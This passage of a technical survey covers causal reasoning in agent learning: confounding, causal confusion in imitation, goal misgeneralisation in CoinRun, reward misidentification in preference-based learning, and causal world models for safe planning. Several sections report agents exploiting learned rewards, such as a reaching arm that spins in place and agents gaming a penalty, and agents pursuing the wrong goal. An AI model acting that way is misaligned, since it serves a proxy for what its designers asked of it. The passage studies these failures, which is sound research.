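Schulte and Poupart divide counterfactual questions into two kinds. A what-if question concerns a different action and ignores the actual outcome, such as what would have happened if a player had shot instead of passing. A hindsight question also uses the outcome, for example whether a shot would have gone in, given that the team scored after the pass.

A learner who sees the reasons for the actions can answer what-if questions from ordinary success rates. If a healthy player passed, a shot would have had a 30% chance, because the decision to pass reveals nothing further that matters. For the coach, the decision is informative. Of the 500 passes in the records, injured players made 400, so a player who passed is injured with probability 0.8. Had the passers shot instead, they would have scored

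0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14

or 14% of the time. The coach thus faces three different figures for the same kind of shot: 26% for players who chose to shoot, 20% for players under orders, and 14% for players who chose to pass.

Hindsight questions need a structural causal model even in online learning, because the outcome is evidence about things nobody could see at the time. In the earlier example, the later goal revealed that the goalkeeper was unfit. That inference relies on an equation linking goals to the goalkeeper's fitness, and experiments may not be enough to determine that equation.

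An agent can usually choose well without hindsight. Schulte and Poupart remark in their slides that the use of hindsight is unclear because future outcomes are unknown when a decision is made, though they mention generating extra training data as an interesting suggestion. A more obvious use is explaining a particular failure, for example by asking whether a car would have avoided a collision by braking earlier. An agent may have learned every effect it needs to drive well and still provide no basis for answering that question.

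### Learning when the records hide the reasons

If somebody has recorded the confounder, the learner can correct for it with the back-door adjustment formula:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, z) × P(z), summed over all values z

Here z stands for variables that the action does not influence and that account for all of the non-causal correlation between action and outcome. In the hockey example, z is the player's health, and the formula gives the success rate of ordered shots calculated earlier, 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.20.

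Schulte and Poupart doubt how useful the formula is offline, because the learner lacks a variable it requires. The formula helps when the records contain more than the agent will see in deployment, for example if the team doctor releases last season's injury list. The records must also include every combination of action and confounder. In Schulte and Poupart's version of the example, injured players never shoot, so match records could not provide a success rate for their shots. The rate of zero that they enter comes from the assumed model.

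Without a record of the confounder, a learner needs other assumptions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) relies on observable variables that serve as proxies for the hidden one. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give up on finding the exact effect and compute the worst result compatible with the data. When the demonstrator took the action in question, their learner uses the recorded result. When the demonstrator did something else, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next situation. For a single decision in the hockey example, where the lowest reward is 0 goals, this gives

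P(goal | do(shoot)) ≥ 0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.13

The corresponding guarantee for passes is 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.115. Both guarantees are true, since the real figures are 20% and 23%. But a coach who chose the action with the higher guarantee would wrongly order shots. The method protects against an unexpectedly bad result but doesn't ensure the best choice.

Li and colleagues tested a neural-network version on 12 Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, while the learners saw it with parts masked, such as the opponent's side in the table-tennis game Pong. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, their method averaged 1.04. DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run score of each action, averaged 0.10 with the same kind of demonstrations.

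Confounding probably explains only part of this large gap. A DQN that played the masked games itself, and so had no hidden reasons for its actions, averaged 0.13 after a million steps. Li and colleagues report that it usually began to improve after three million, which suggests that it was learning slowly rather than being misled. Their bound also gives lower values to actions that the demonstrator rarely took, which favours staying close to a strong player. The 12-game comparison includes neither a plain imitator nor a standard offline algorithm that also penalises rare actions, so it cannot separate that benefit from the handling of confounders. The proof also assumes a finite set of actions, known limits on the reward, and hidden factors that are drawn afresh at every step, whereas an opponent's position in Pong and a player's health change gradually.

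Stronger assumptions can yield an exact answer. One common approach uses an instrumental variable, which affects the action but is unrelated to the confounder and affects the outcome only through the action. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains the idea with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a learner may conclude that more expensive tickets sell better. But fuel costs change ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly, so the learner can find the effect of price from the sales that follow such changes.

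Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, adapt this to imitation. Their expert knows things that the records omit, such as holidays, and noise that not even the expert sees disturbs both the situations and the recorded actions. The instrument is the history up to k steps ago, which influences the present situation but is independent of the present noise. The method looks for a policy π whose errors average zero for every such older history:

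E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

Here aₜ is the recorded action and hₜ is the full history so far. The policy can partly infer from this history what the expert knew. The derivation assumes that the noise adds to the expert's intended action, that noise k steps apart is independent, and that the designer knows k or an upper limit on it.

In simulations of ticket pricing and three walking robots, the method came closer to the expert's score than the alternatives. In the ticket simulation, direct copying did little better than random actions. The method's advantage shrank as k grew, because older histories are less informative about the present. The simulations contained the kind of noise the method assumes. Shao and colleagues concede that data generally cannot confirm the value of k, and that the method does not suit every field, especially healthcare, where confounders often do more than add noise.

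### A correct effect in a changed environment

Schulte and Poupart's result covers one kind of distribution shift, in which a new policy replaces the old one and nothing else changes. Shots still turn into goals as before, so the estimates still apply. For changes in the environment or the agent, they point to separate research on when causal knowledge transfers.

The hockey example shows why this needs separate treatment. Suppose a coach gives random orders for a season and correctly finds that ordered shots succeed 20% of the time and passes 23%. The coach then moves to a team where only a quarter of the players are injured. Ordered shots now succeed 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 25% of the time, so ordering passes becomes a mistake. A learner who sees injuries can still use the rule that healthy players shoot and injured ones pass. But if better goalkeepers halve the success rate of every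 shot while passes stay at 23%, that rule fails too, because healthy players now score on only 15% of their shots.

This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem that highly adaptable agents must have learned a causal model. The theorem is about agents that have to cope with interventions on every variable that matters for the score, whereas an online learner in a single environment intervenes only through its own actions. Such a learner may know exactly what its actions do in each situation it can recognise, but still rely on an unreliable cue to recognise the situation.

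Suppose the learner sees bandages instead of injuries, and during training every injured player wears one and nobody else does. The learner will correctly find by trial and error that bandaged players should pass. If healthy players later start wearing bandages as a precaution, the learner will choose passing for them too, because it has experimented with shooting and passing but never with who wears a bandage.

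## Experiments in which policies rely on the wrong cue

Researchers have trained many agents that fail like the hypothetical player who learns to look for bandages instead of injuries. The failure occurs when agents copy a demonstrator, learn by trial and error, or learn what to value from people's preferences. These experiments give stronger evidence for the failure than for causal reasoning as the cure, because several remedies that work contain no causal model.

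### How a brake light can spoil a driver

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave causal confusion its name. It studies behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the preceding observation. In the opening example, two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One is given images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, so it doesn't brake until something else has applied the brake and turned on the light.

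Training favours the bad rule if it matches the driver's actions more often than a better rule does. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 video frames in every 200, and the light lags by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it agrees with the driver 99% of the time. A rule that looks for pedestrians but misjudges four frames in 200 agrees 98% of the time. A test on recordings kept out of training would also favour the first rule, because the light predicts braking just as well there.

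The driver's previous action is a confounder, because braking at one moment both switches on the light and makes braking at the next moment likely. In the recordings, the light is therefore evidence that the driver has seen the pedestrian. Once the imitator takes over, the light shows only whether the imitator itself has just braked. De Haan and colleagues point out that an experiment would expose the mistake, because switching the light on by hand would not make a human driver brake. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that correctly predicts the expert's response to every such intervention must know which observed variables influence the expert.

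### Adding the previous action to the input

The car is an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Agents trained by reinforcement learning provided the demonstrations. In one version of each task, the imitator also received the demonstrator's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit in the corner of the screen. In the other version, the extra number was random noise or the screen had no digit. Both versions used the same demonstrations and network designs.

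Imitators that didn't see the cue approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the imitator that saw the digit predicted the demonstrator's moves in new recordings more accurately but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues added this cue deliberately, but they also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues in which the misleading input occurred naturally. In a realistic driving game, a network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than a network without it. When the two networks drove, however, the one given the path went only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

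### One network for a billion graphs

The proposed remedy looks for the variables that influence the expert. With n observed variables there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs, one for each possible set of causes, which for 30 variables means about a billion. Training a policy for each is impossible, so de Haan and colleagues train a single network f that can play the part of any of them:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

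X is the list of observed variables, and G is a mask, a list of n zeros and ones. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, which hides every variable whose mask value is 0. At each training step, the program draws a random mask, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the visible variables. After training, choosing a mask selects a policy.

The recordings alone could not identify the right mask. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action, more than one of the two real causes (0.38 bits) and almost as much as the other (0.71). A standard causal discovery method would check whether each variable still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. With those known, all three variables shared less than 0.03 bits with the action, because in this task the past completely determines the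 present state. The method would therefore have found no influence on the expert from any of them.

The second stage collects new information in one of two ways. The program can find situations in which the masked policies disagree most and query the expert for the right action there. Or it can run a policy for a whole episode and record the total reward. It then weights each variable by the rewards from episodes in which that variable was visible, and tries masks with high total weights more often. The weighting avoids testing every mask but assumes that the variables contribute separately.

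With trial runs, the search found the correct variables in MountainCar and Hopper after tens of episodes and closed most of the gap in score. For the Atari games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 variables. In Pong and UpNDown, the search then did as well as an imitator trained on compressed images without the digit, and it clearly improved results in Enduro. Expert queries did not help in the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring points.

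The method also needs variables that separate causes from irrelevant cues. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar variables with a random rotation, the score dropped from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries, and from −137 to −145 after 30 trial runs. They write that they validated the method only in synthetic settings simpler than the realistic ones that motivated it.

The masks also make the policy interpretable to a limited extent. In Pong, the researchers gave random values to the variables that the search had rejected and turned the result back into images. The ball and paddles stayed in place while the digit changed. A person can therefore see what information is available to the policy. This part of the explanation is faithful by construction, since a hidden variable cannot affect the action. The masks don't show how the policy turns the ball's position into a move.

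### Agents that run past the coin

An agent that learns online can still make such mistakes, even though it sees the consequences of its own actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for, is called goal misgeneralisation.

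Agents that ignore the coin often pick it up anyway because it lies in their way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the altered levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The standard agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also investigated which cue had replaced the coin. In training the coin lay next to a wall, so the agent could have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it reached it, which suggests it was simply moving right. The agent's critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Maps of the pixels that most affected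 the critic had left the coin's importance unclear, because they highlighted the wall and occasionally the coin. Comparing the critic's estimates for images with and without a coin resolved the question. This is good evidence that interventions help in interpreting agents, although this agent had no causal model to inspect.

The same pattern appeared in other games. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This is hardly an error, because nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and a causal discovery method given the same experience could not have determined this either.

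Changing the training levels largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them made agents much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. The maze agents, by contrast, kept using location as a cue until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

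### Rewards learned from comparisons

Designers often cannot write down a reward for what they want, so they have a network learn one from people's preferences. The network sees pairs of recorded behaviours with a label for the better one. It learns a reward r such that

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two behaviours. If these are 1 and 2, for example, the predicted probability that people prefer B is 73%. An agent then learns by trial and error to obtain as much of this reward as possible. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term reward confusion for causal confusion that arises in the first of these steps.

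Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They computed preferences from a known true reward, so they could also train a second agent on that reward for comparison. Each network learned from 52,326 preference pairs.

| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
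|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The agents found behaviour that scored highly under the learned rewards, so the trial-and-error stage was not at fault. In the reaching task, the arm spun on the spot and received a learned reward of 45, while the agent that reached the target would have received 3.4. Fast movement had correlated slightly with success in the recordings. Maps of how the learned reward responded to each input showed the fault clearly, so the researchers could diagnose it without a causal model, but only after the agent had failed.

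When Tien and colleagues removed inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint speeds, the reaching arm improved greatly but the feeding robot did not. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from zero to 1% in scratching. The scratching robot improved greatly once the researchers gave the network an extra input indicating whether a scratch had just taken place. The network already had all the information needed to work this out but had not learned to do so.

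These failures occurred even with perfectly consistent preferences. Simulated human errors made the failures worse, and accuracy on new pairs often did not reveal them. Real preferences could contain other biases that this experiment does not represent.

### Asking people what matters

Some recent remedies get the causal information from the demonstrator. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. Their imitator learns to predict the person's actions, and a second training objective pushes the activity in its image-processing layers towards the places the person looked at. This assumes that people look at what influences their decisions. The imitator needs no eye tracker after training.

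On average, the method scored 13% higher than behavioural cloning in the ordinary games and 27% higher when the screen also showed the previous action. The 179% in the paper's abstract compares this gain with the gains of other methods, and is not an increase in score. The remedy was incomplete, since in 11 of the 15 games the gaze-trained imitator with the previous action on screen scored less than a plain imitator without it. In the driving simulator, the gain over cloning was 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. These similar gains suggest that gaze helps the network process images in general, as well as protecting it from misleading cues.

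Banayeeanzade and colleagues also describe their agents as highly interpretable, because pictures of the network's activity highlight cyclists and oncoming cars. But the training procedure rewards pictures that resemble human gaze, so the highlighting does not show that these objects determine the agent's actions. Testing that would require removing the cyclist and checking whether the car still waits.

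In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) ask the teacher more directly which objects matter. The teacher sticks small markers on some and names others aloud, for example by saying "pick up the cup". Software blacks out the rest of each image, and the robot learns the task from what remains. Another network then learns to extract the same information from complete images, so the robot can later work without markers or instructions.

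Their analysis shows why demonstrations may not be enough. Suppose a bowl always stands 20 cm to the left of the cup that a robot must grasp. "Go to the cup" and "go 20 cm to the right of the bowl" then both fit every demonstration, as does any weighted average of them. A robot that weights the two rules equally will miss the cup by 5 cm if someone moves only the bowl by 10 cm. More demonstrations with the same arrangement would not show which rule is right, but a marker on the cup would.

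In a simulated task, robots learned from 120 demonstrations to pick up a block from the left or right side of a table. The marker-trained robot could almost always pick it up from the middle too, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But part of this advantage may come from extra data. The network that interprets complete images also trained on scenes with the block in new places, labelled with the block's position. These scenes contained no demonstrated actions, but they covered the positions where the other methods failed.

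In one study, ten volunteers each spent five minutes teaching a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine by demonstration alone, and five minutes teaching it with markers and speech as well. With equal teaching time, robots succeeded in more than 77% of trials with the additional information and about 40% without it. Much of the difference came from picking up the cup, which the robots failed to do in 15% of trials with the information and 48% without it. The cup always started in the same place but the objects around it moved, so distraction is a plausible cause, though simpler images may also have made the grasp easier to learn from so few examples.

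### A learned mask for a two-armed robot

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the masks of de Haan and colleagues to a modern imitation method, without hints from a person. A simulated robot picks up a red cube with one arm and passes it to the other. During training, six other cubes were always in the same places on the table. When the researchers removed them for the test, a standard imitator's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, while that of Causal-ACT, the version with a learned mask, fell from 96% to 82%.

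| Training and mask | Success without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| Standard imitator, six fixed cubes | 23% |
| Standard imitator, always six cubes, varied places and colours | 34% |
| Standard imitator, one to six cubes equally often, varied places and colours | 91% |
| Masked imitator, random mask | 48% |
| Masked imitator, mask chosen by trial runs | 82% |
| Masked imitator, nothing hidden | 2% |

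Training with random masks accounts for a good part of the improvement, since even a random mask in the test doubled the standard imitator's success rate. The rest came from 50 trial runs in which the program scored different masks by the reward they earned. The causal information came from this reward, which plain imitation does not use. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the extra cubes were present in the trial runs. If they were absent, the program chose its mask under the same conditions as the test.

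It is also doubtful that the search found a causal graph, although the mask it selected worked. The mask covers 153,600 image features, and 50 scores cannot determine that many yes-or-no values. Chen and colleagues prove that the relation between the true causes and the action is well defined even when image features influence one another, but this does not show that a short search will find those causes.

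It is also unclear whether the standard imitator relied on a spurious correlation. Objects that look the same in every demonstration cannot correlate with the action, except when an arm covers one. After the change, the standard imitator still touched the right cube in 87% of trials, about as often as the masked one, and mostly failed at lifting it or passing it on. It may have failed only because the image was unfamiliar.

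### Compounding errors and narrow data

A rival explanation of these failures is that the policy encounters unfamiliar inputs. A cloned policy makes small mistakes, which lead to situations slightly unlike those in the demonstrations, where further mistakes are more likely. Researchers call this change in inputs covariate shift. Even at a constant error rate of 1% per step, a policy would get through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. The standard correction, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the imitator act, collects the expert's choice of action in the situations it reaches, and adds those choices to the training data. If compounding errors and narrow data are the whole problem, such corrections or more varied demonstrations should solve it without a causal model.

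The experiments with the previous action rule out the simplest version of this explanation. Both imitators had the same demonstrations and the same opportunity to accumulate errors, but the one that didn't see the previous action did better, so the extra cue must have caused the difference. Covariate shift was still necessary for the harm, because the cue became misleading only when the imitator's actions replaced the expert's.

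The CoinRun agents learned from their own actions throughout training, so they had the practice in situations of their own making that a cloned policy lacks. They still ran past the coin, because it had been at the end of every training level. Data from the agent's own behaviour is therefore not enough if the misleading correlation holds throughout training.

However, the imitators could recover without a causal graph. DAgger reached good scores despite the added cue, after hundreds of expert answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. In Hopper, the cue made no significant difference to GAIL, a method in which an imitator practises until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations as a whole. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes and the mask search only tens, so the search saved a great deal of data in a simple task with clearly separated variables.

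Some of that saving may come from the reward. The more successful version of the search tries many policies and keeps what scores well, an advantage that cloning and DAgger lack. A fair comparison would train ordinary imitators that differ only in their random starting weights, then select the best after the same number of trial runs. Neither de Haan and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report this comparison.

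More varied data can itself supply causal information. A designer who places coins at random is intervening on their position, and the agent can then learn from ordinary rewards that the coin matters and the end of the level does not. The agent does not need a causal graph, but the designer has to know which correlation to break. In the experiment with the two-armed robot, varying the positions and colours of six cubes hardly helped. Varying their number as well raised success above that of the learned mask, even though every training scene had at least one extra cube.

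The feeding robot is the clearest case in which a correct causal graph would not have made up for narrow data. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned that moving the spoon further back was always better, and the robot moved it past the mouth and behind the head. The spoon's position relative to the mouth does determine the true reward, so a graph with an arrow from one to the other would have been right. But the network had learned the wrong equation for that arrow, and it needed examples from behind the head to correct it. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising agents for departing from the recorded behaviour, but the agents learned to exploit the penalty too and performed even worse.

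## Simulation experiments that build causal structure into an agent

The imitators in the previous section went wrong partly because their networks could use any input to predict any output. A designer can restrict which inputs are used for each output by building causal structure into the agent's world model. Researchers usually test such agents in simulation, where they know the true causes, can change them, and can compare the agent's learned causal graph with the true one.

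### One mechanism for each variable

A conventional world model is a single network that predicts the entire next state from the entire current state and the action. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, call this a dense model and illustrate its weakness with a robot in a room that has two doors and a wall clock. The model predicts the angle of door A from everything in the room, including door B and the clock. If the clock shows a time that never occurred in training, the prediction for door A may be wrong, even though the clock does not affect the door.

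A causal world model instead has one small network per variable, called its mechanism:

xᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(direct causes of xᵢ at time t) + noise

A learned graph determines which inputs each mechanism receives. Training often penalises each arrow to keep the graph sparse, so that, for example, the mechanism for door A receives the door's angle and the robot's action but not the clock. In the strictest version of the design, an action that sets a variable works like do(X = x), so the chosen value replaces that variable's mechanism.

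Modelling each variable with a separate causal mechanism should help an agent predict the effects of new combinations of actions. With ten variables, there are ten kinds of action that set one variable and 45 that set two. A causal model trained only on actions that set one variable can predict the effect of setting two by replacing their mechanisms and running the other eight as before. For a dense network, the pair is an unfamiliar combination of inputs, and nothing in the network's design determines how it will respond. The causal model may also fail if another variable depends on both of the variables being set, because that variable's mechanism may not have been trained on their combination of values.

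There is less reason to expect causal structure to help with familiar actions. Schulte and Poupart's lemma implies that a learner that sees all the reasons for the recorded actions can estimate the effects of those actions by ordinary prediction. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, makes the same point and predicts that causal structure will help most when data are scarce relative to the size of the system and when the agent considers actions unlike those in training.

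### Learning which arrows to keep

Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), the method of Wang, Xiao and colleagues, draws an arrow from one variable to another if the first improves a prediction that already uses everything else. For each pair it estimates the conditional mutual information:

CMI = E[ log p(next xⱼ | action, all variables) − log p(next xⱼ | action, all variables except xᵢ) ]

If including xᵢ improves the prediction of xⱼ by more than a threshold, xᵢ gets an arrow to xⱼ. The clock adds nothing to the prediction of door A, so it gets no arrow to door A. The proof that the arrows are causal assumes that the agent observes every relevant variable and that no two variables carry the same information. For example, a robot's state may list both the angles of its joints and the position of its hand. The angles determine the position, so leaving out the position makes no prediction worse,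 and the test can miss a real influence.

CDL then drops variables, such as the clock, that the agent cannot change and that do not affect what its actions do. This helps the agent learn new tasks faster but excludes any that involve the clock, such as opening a door at one o'clock. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and keeps only the variables a particular task requires, because many tasks involve only one or a few of the things an agent can control.

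Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested CDL on a simulated chemistry task and a table-top robot. In some of the complex environments, the accuracy of dense models fell by 60 to 90% in unseen states, while CDL's accuracy stayed about the same. The causal links CDL learned were largely correct. But the method needs a list of meaningful state variables to start from, and a robot with a camera would first have to extract these from its images.

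Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, controlled for another possible explanation by giving every model the same network architecture. The models differed in which inputs they could use and in how they were trained. They predicted each variable from the others in synthetic systems of 10 or 20 variables, after an intervention not seen in training. Models restricted to each variable's direct causes predicted better than unrestricted models when training data were scarce, and their advantage was greater in sparse graphs.

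A model that used both the causes and the effects of each variable did even better on average. Effects are often informative. For example, umbrella sales usually indicate rain, but not when a shop is giving umbrellas away. Similarly, models that relied on effects failed badly when the researchers intervened on one of those effects. With 1,000 training examples, all the models had similar average scores, and the difference appeared only when the researchers looked separately at the variables whose effects they had manipulated. An average over many kinds of change can therefore hide the failure that causal models are supposed to prevent.

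### A planner that rejects unsafe actions

In Madapathi's experiment, an agent simulates each available action three steps ahead. It discards actions that would push a safety variable over a threshold, picks the most promising of the rest, and takes no action if none remain. The motivating example is a program that changes a database and silently removes a rule that other services depend on, so the harm appears only a step or two later.

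The seven environments are random causal graphs, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each model trained on 10,000 steps, and in about half of them the simulation set one random variable to a random value. Madapathi chose the variable with the most direct and indirect causes as the safety variable, so that predicting harm meant tracing an action's effects through the graph. The agent was tested on 300 episodes with six possible actions in each. In one version of the test, each action set a single variable, as in training, and in the other, each action set two at once, which had never happened in training.

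The three baselines were a simple model that compresses its observations (Vanilla VAE), a recurrent model in the style of the world-model agent Dreamer, and a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The causal model has an advantage because its design specifies what an action does to the variable it sets. Madapathi therefore also tested each baseline with a "do-wrapper", code that writes the chosen values into the model's prediction and leaves the model to predict the rest. Any remaining difference must come from what the models have learned about the environment.

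The main measure is the rate of excess safety violations:

excess = (v − v_oracle) / (v_no-model − v_oracle)

Here v is the share of episodes in which the agent's choice led to a violation. The oracle plans with the true equations, and the no-model planner assumes nothing changes. A score of 0 means the agent does as well as the oracle, and 1 means it does no better than the no-model planner.

| World model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
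|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla VAE | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Vanilla VAE with do-wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Causal model, all arrows kept | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Causal model, learned sparse graph | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Causal model, true graph supplied | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Causal model on learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

For familiar actions on the 10-variable graphs, the causal model's score of 0.25 is not clearly better than the best baseline's 0.31, and the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. Averaged over the five graphs, it violated the safety condition in about 14% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline and 9% for the oracle. For unseen pairs of settings, the causal model scored 0.18 and the best baseline 0.28, and the causal model was safer than each baseline in at least 13 of 15 runs.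 On the 20-variable graphs, it scored 0.41 for single settings, compared with 0.53 for the best baseline, a Dreamer-style model with the do-wrapper, but this comparison includes only two graphs.

The learned graph matched the true one exactly in all 15 runs on the 10-variable graphs. On the larger graphs, it missed two to four of about 60 arrows and added no false ones. The causal model had a lower three-step prediction error than the baselines in all 396 paired comparisons.

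On unseen pairs with 10 variables, adding the do-wrapper to the VAE improves its score from 0.40 to 0.28, about half of the distance to the causal model's 0.18. The wrapper requires only that the designer know which variables an action sets. Using separate mechanisms but keeping all arrows gives a score of 0.27, hardly better than the VAE with the do-wrapper, so most of the remaining gain comes from the sparse graph. With only 500 training steps, the penalty had not yet removed any arrows, but the causal model still scored 0.09 better on unseen pairs than the VAE with the do-wrapper. This suggests that separate mechanisms help when data are scarce.

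These results agree with Madapathi's predictions, but Madapathi calls the setting the most favourable one for the causal model and did not tune the baselines for the task. The environments consist of the same kind of equations as the model, with one mechanism per variable and noise added at the end. Even with the true graph, the planner remained well short of the oracle because it had to learn the equations from noisy observations.

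### The same structure on the wrong variables

The model in the last row of the table has the same architecture but first translates its observations into variables of its own, called latent variables. It did worse than every baseline. When an action sets the first observed variable, this model replaces the mechanism of its first latent variable, but nothing in its training forces those two variables to correspond.

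Suppose the model observes two variables, x₁ and x₂, and has learned the latent variables z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, which contain the same information. Both observed variables start at 0, and an action sets x₁ to 1, so the correct result is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The model instead sets z₁ to 1 and leaves z₂ at 0. This corresponds to x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, so in the model the action has half the intended effect on x₁ and a false effect on x₂.

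A sparse graph is also harder to find in the new variables. Suppose that x₁ loses 10% of its value at each step, x₂ loses 90%, and neither affects the other. The true graph then has no arrow between them. But the first latent variable follows the equation

z₁(t+1) = 0.5 z₁(t) + 0.4 z₂(t)

and so depends on both latent variables. A penalty on arrows now pushes the model away from the correct equation.

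Madapathi's results fit this explanation. On the 10-variable graphs, using the do-wrapper to handle actions from outside reduced the latent model's excess violations from 0.68 to 0.34. Removing the penalty on arrows reduced them almost as much, to 0.35. De Haan and colleagues had seen a milder form of the problem when they mixed the MountainCar variables with a random rotation.

The fault would be easy to miss, because the latent model's one-step predictions on the small graphs were almost as accurate as the baselines' and its graph would look as readable as a correct one. The graph contained about eight errors on average with 10 variables and 62 with 20, so it would be worse than having no graph for a person trying to understand the environment.

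### A 36-fold improvement that disappeared

Madapathi reported in an earlier version of the paper that a latent causal model violated the safety condition in 0.5% of cases and a Transformer in 18%, a 36-fold difference. Madapathi withdrew this claim in the later version.

First, the causal model had learned no causal structure. Its graph had no arrows, while the true graph had eight. The earlier version reported this difference of eight arrows as a sign of precise recovery. Every possible arrow had started exactly at the threshold for being counted, and two penalties in the training objective then pushed them all below it. The model's predictions therefore depended only on the action.

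Second, the task required no causal structure. Every action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, so a model only needed to know that setting a variable to 2 makes it 2. The unsafe values lay between 1.6 and 2.5, outside the training range of −1.5 to 1.5, and the Transformer extrapolated poorly to larger numbers. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values into the training range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2%.

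The other two baselines had failed because the original test applied the safety threshold to their latent variables, which did not correspond to the observed ones. When Madapathi applied the threshold to their predicted observations instead, neither baseline had any violations.

A comparison with an empty graph would have exposed the first mistake. Ten variables allow 90 arrows from one variable to another. If eight of them exist, a graph with no arrows correctly leaves out the other 82, which gives it an accuracy of 91%.

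### An agent that never sees the misleading inputs

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their causal agent was almost completely protected against spurious correlations in Study A, the first experiment in their survey. The task is CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent normally receives four measurements: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The researchers added eight numbers that hinted at the best action during training but were pure noise in the test. The standard agent, trained with the common reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, received all 12 numbers, while the causal agent, CausalPPO, received only the four real measurements.

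| Version of the task | Standard agent, hints valid | Standard agent, hints random | Causal agent, hints valid | Causal agent, hints random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pole | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Long pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

By the researchers' measure, the causal agent, CausalPPO, avoids 99.8 to 100% of the standard agent's drop in score. But the researchers had removed the misleading inputs by hand, so nothing it observes differs between training and test, and its score could change only by chance. CausalPPO is ordinary PPO with fewer inputs, and it neither learns nor uses a causal graph.

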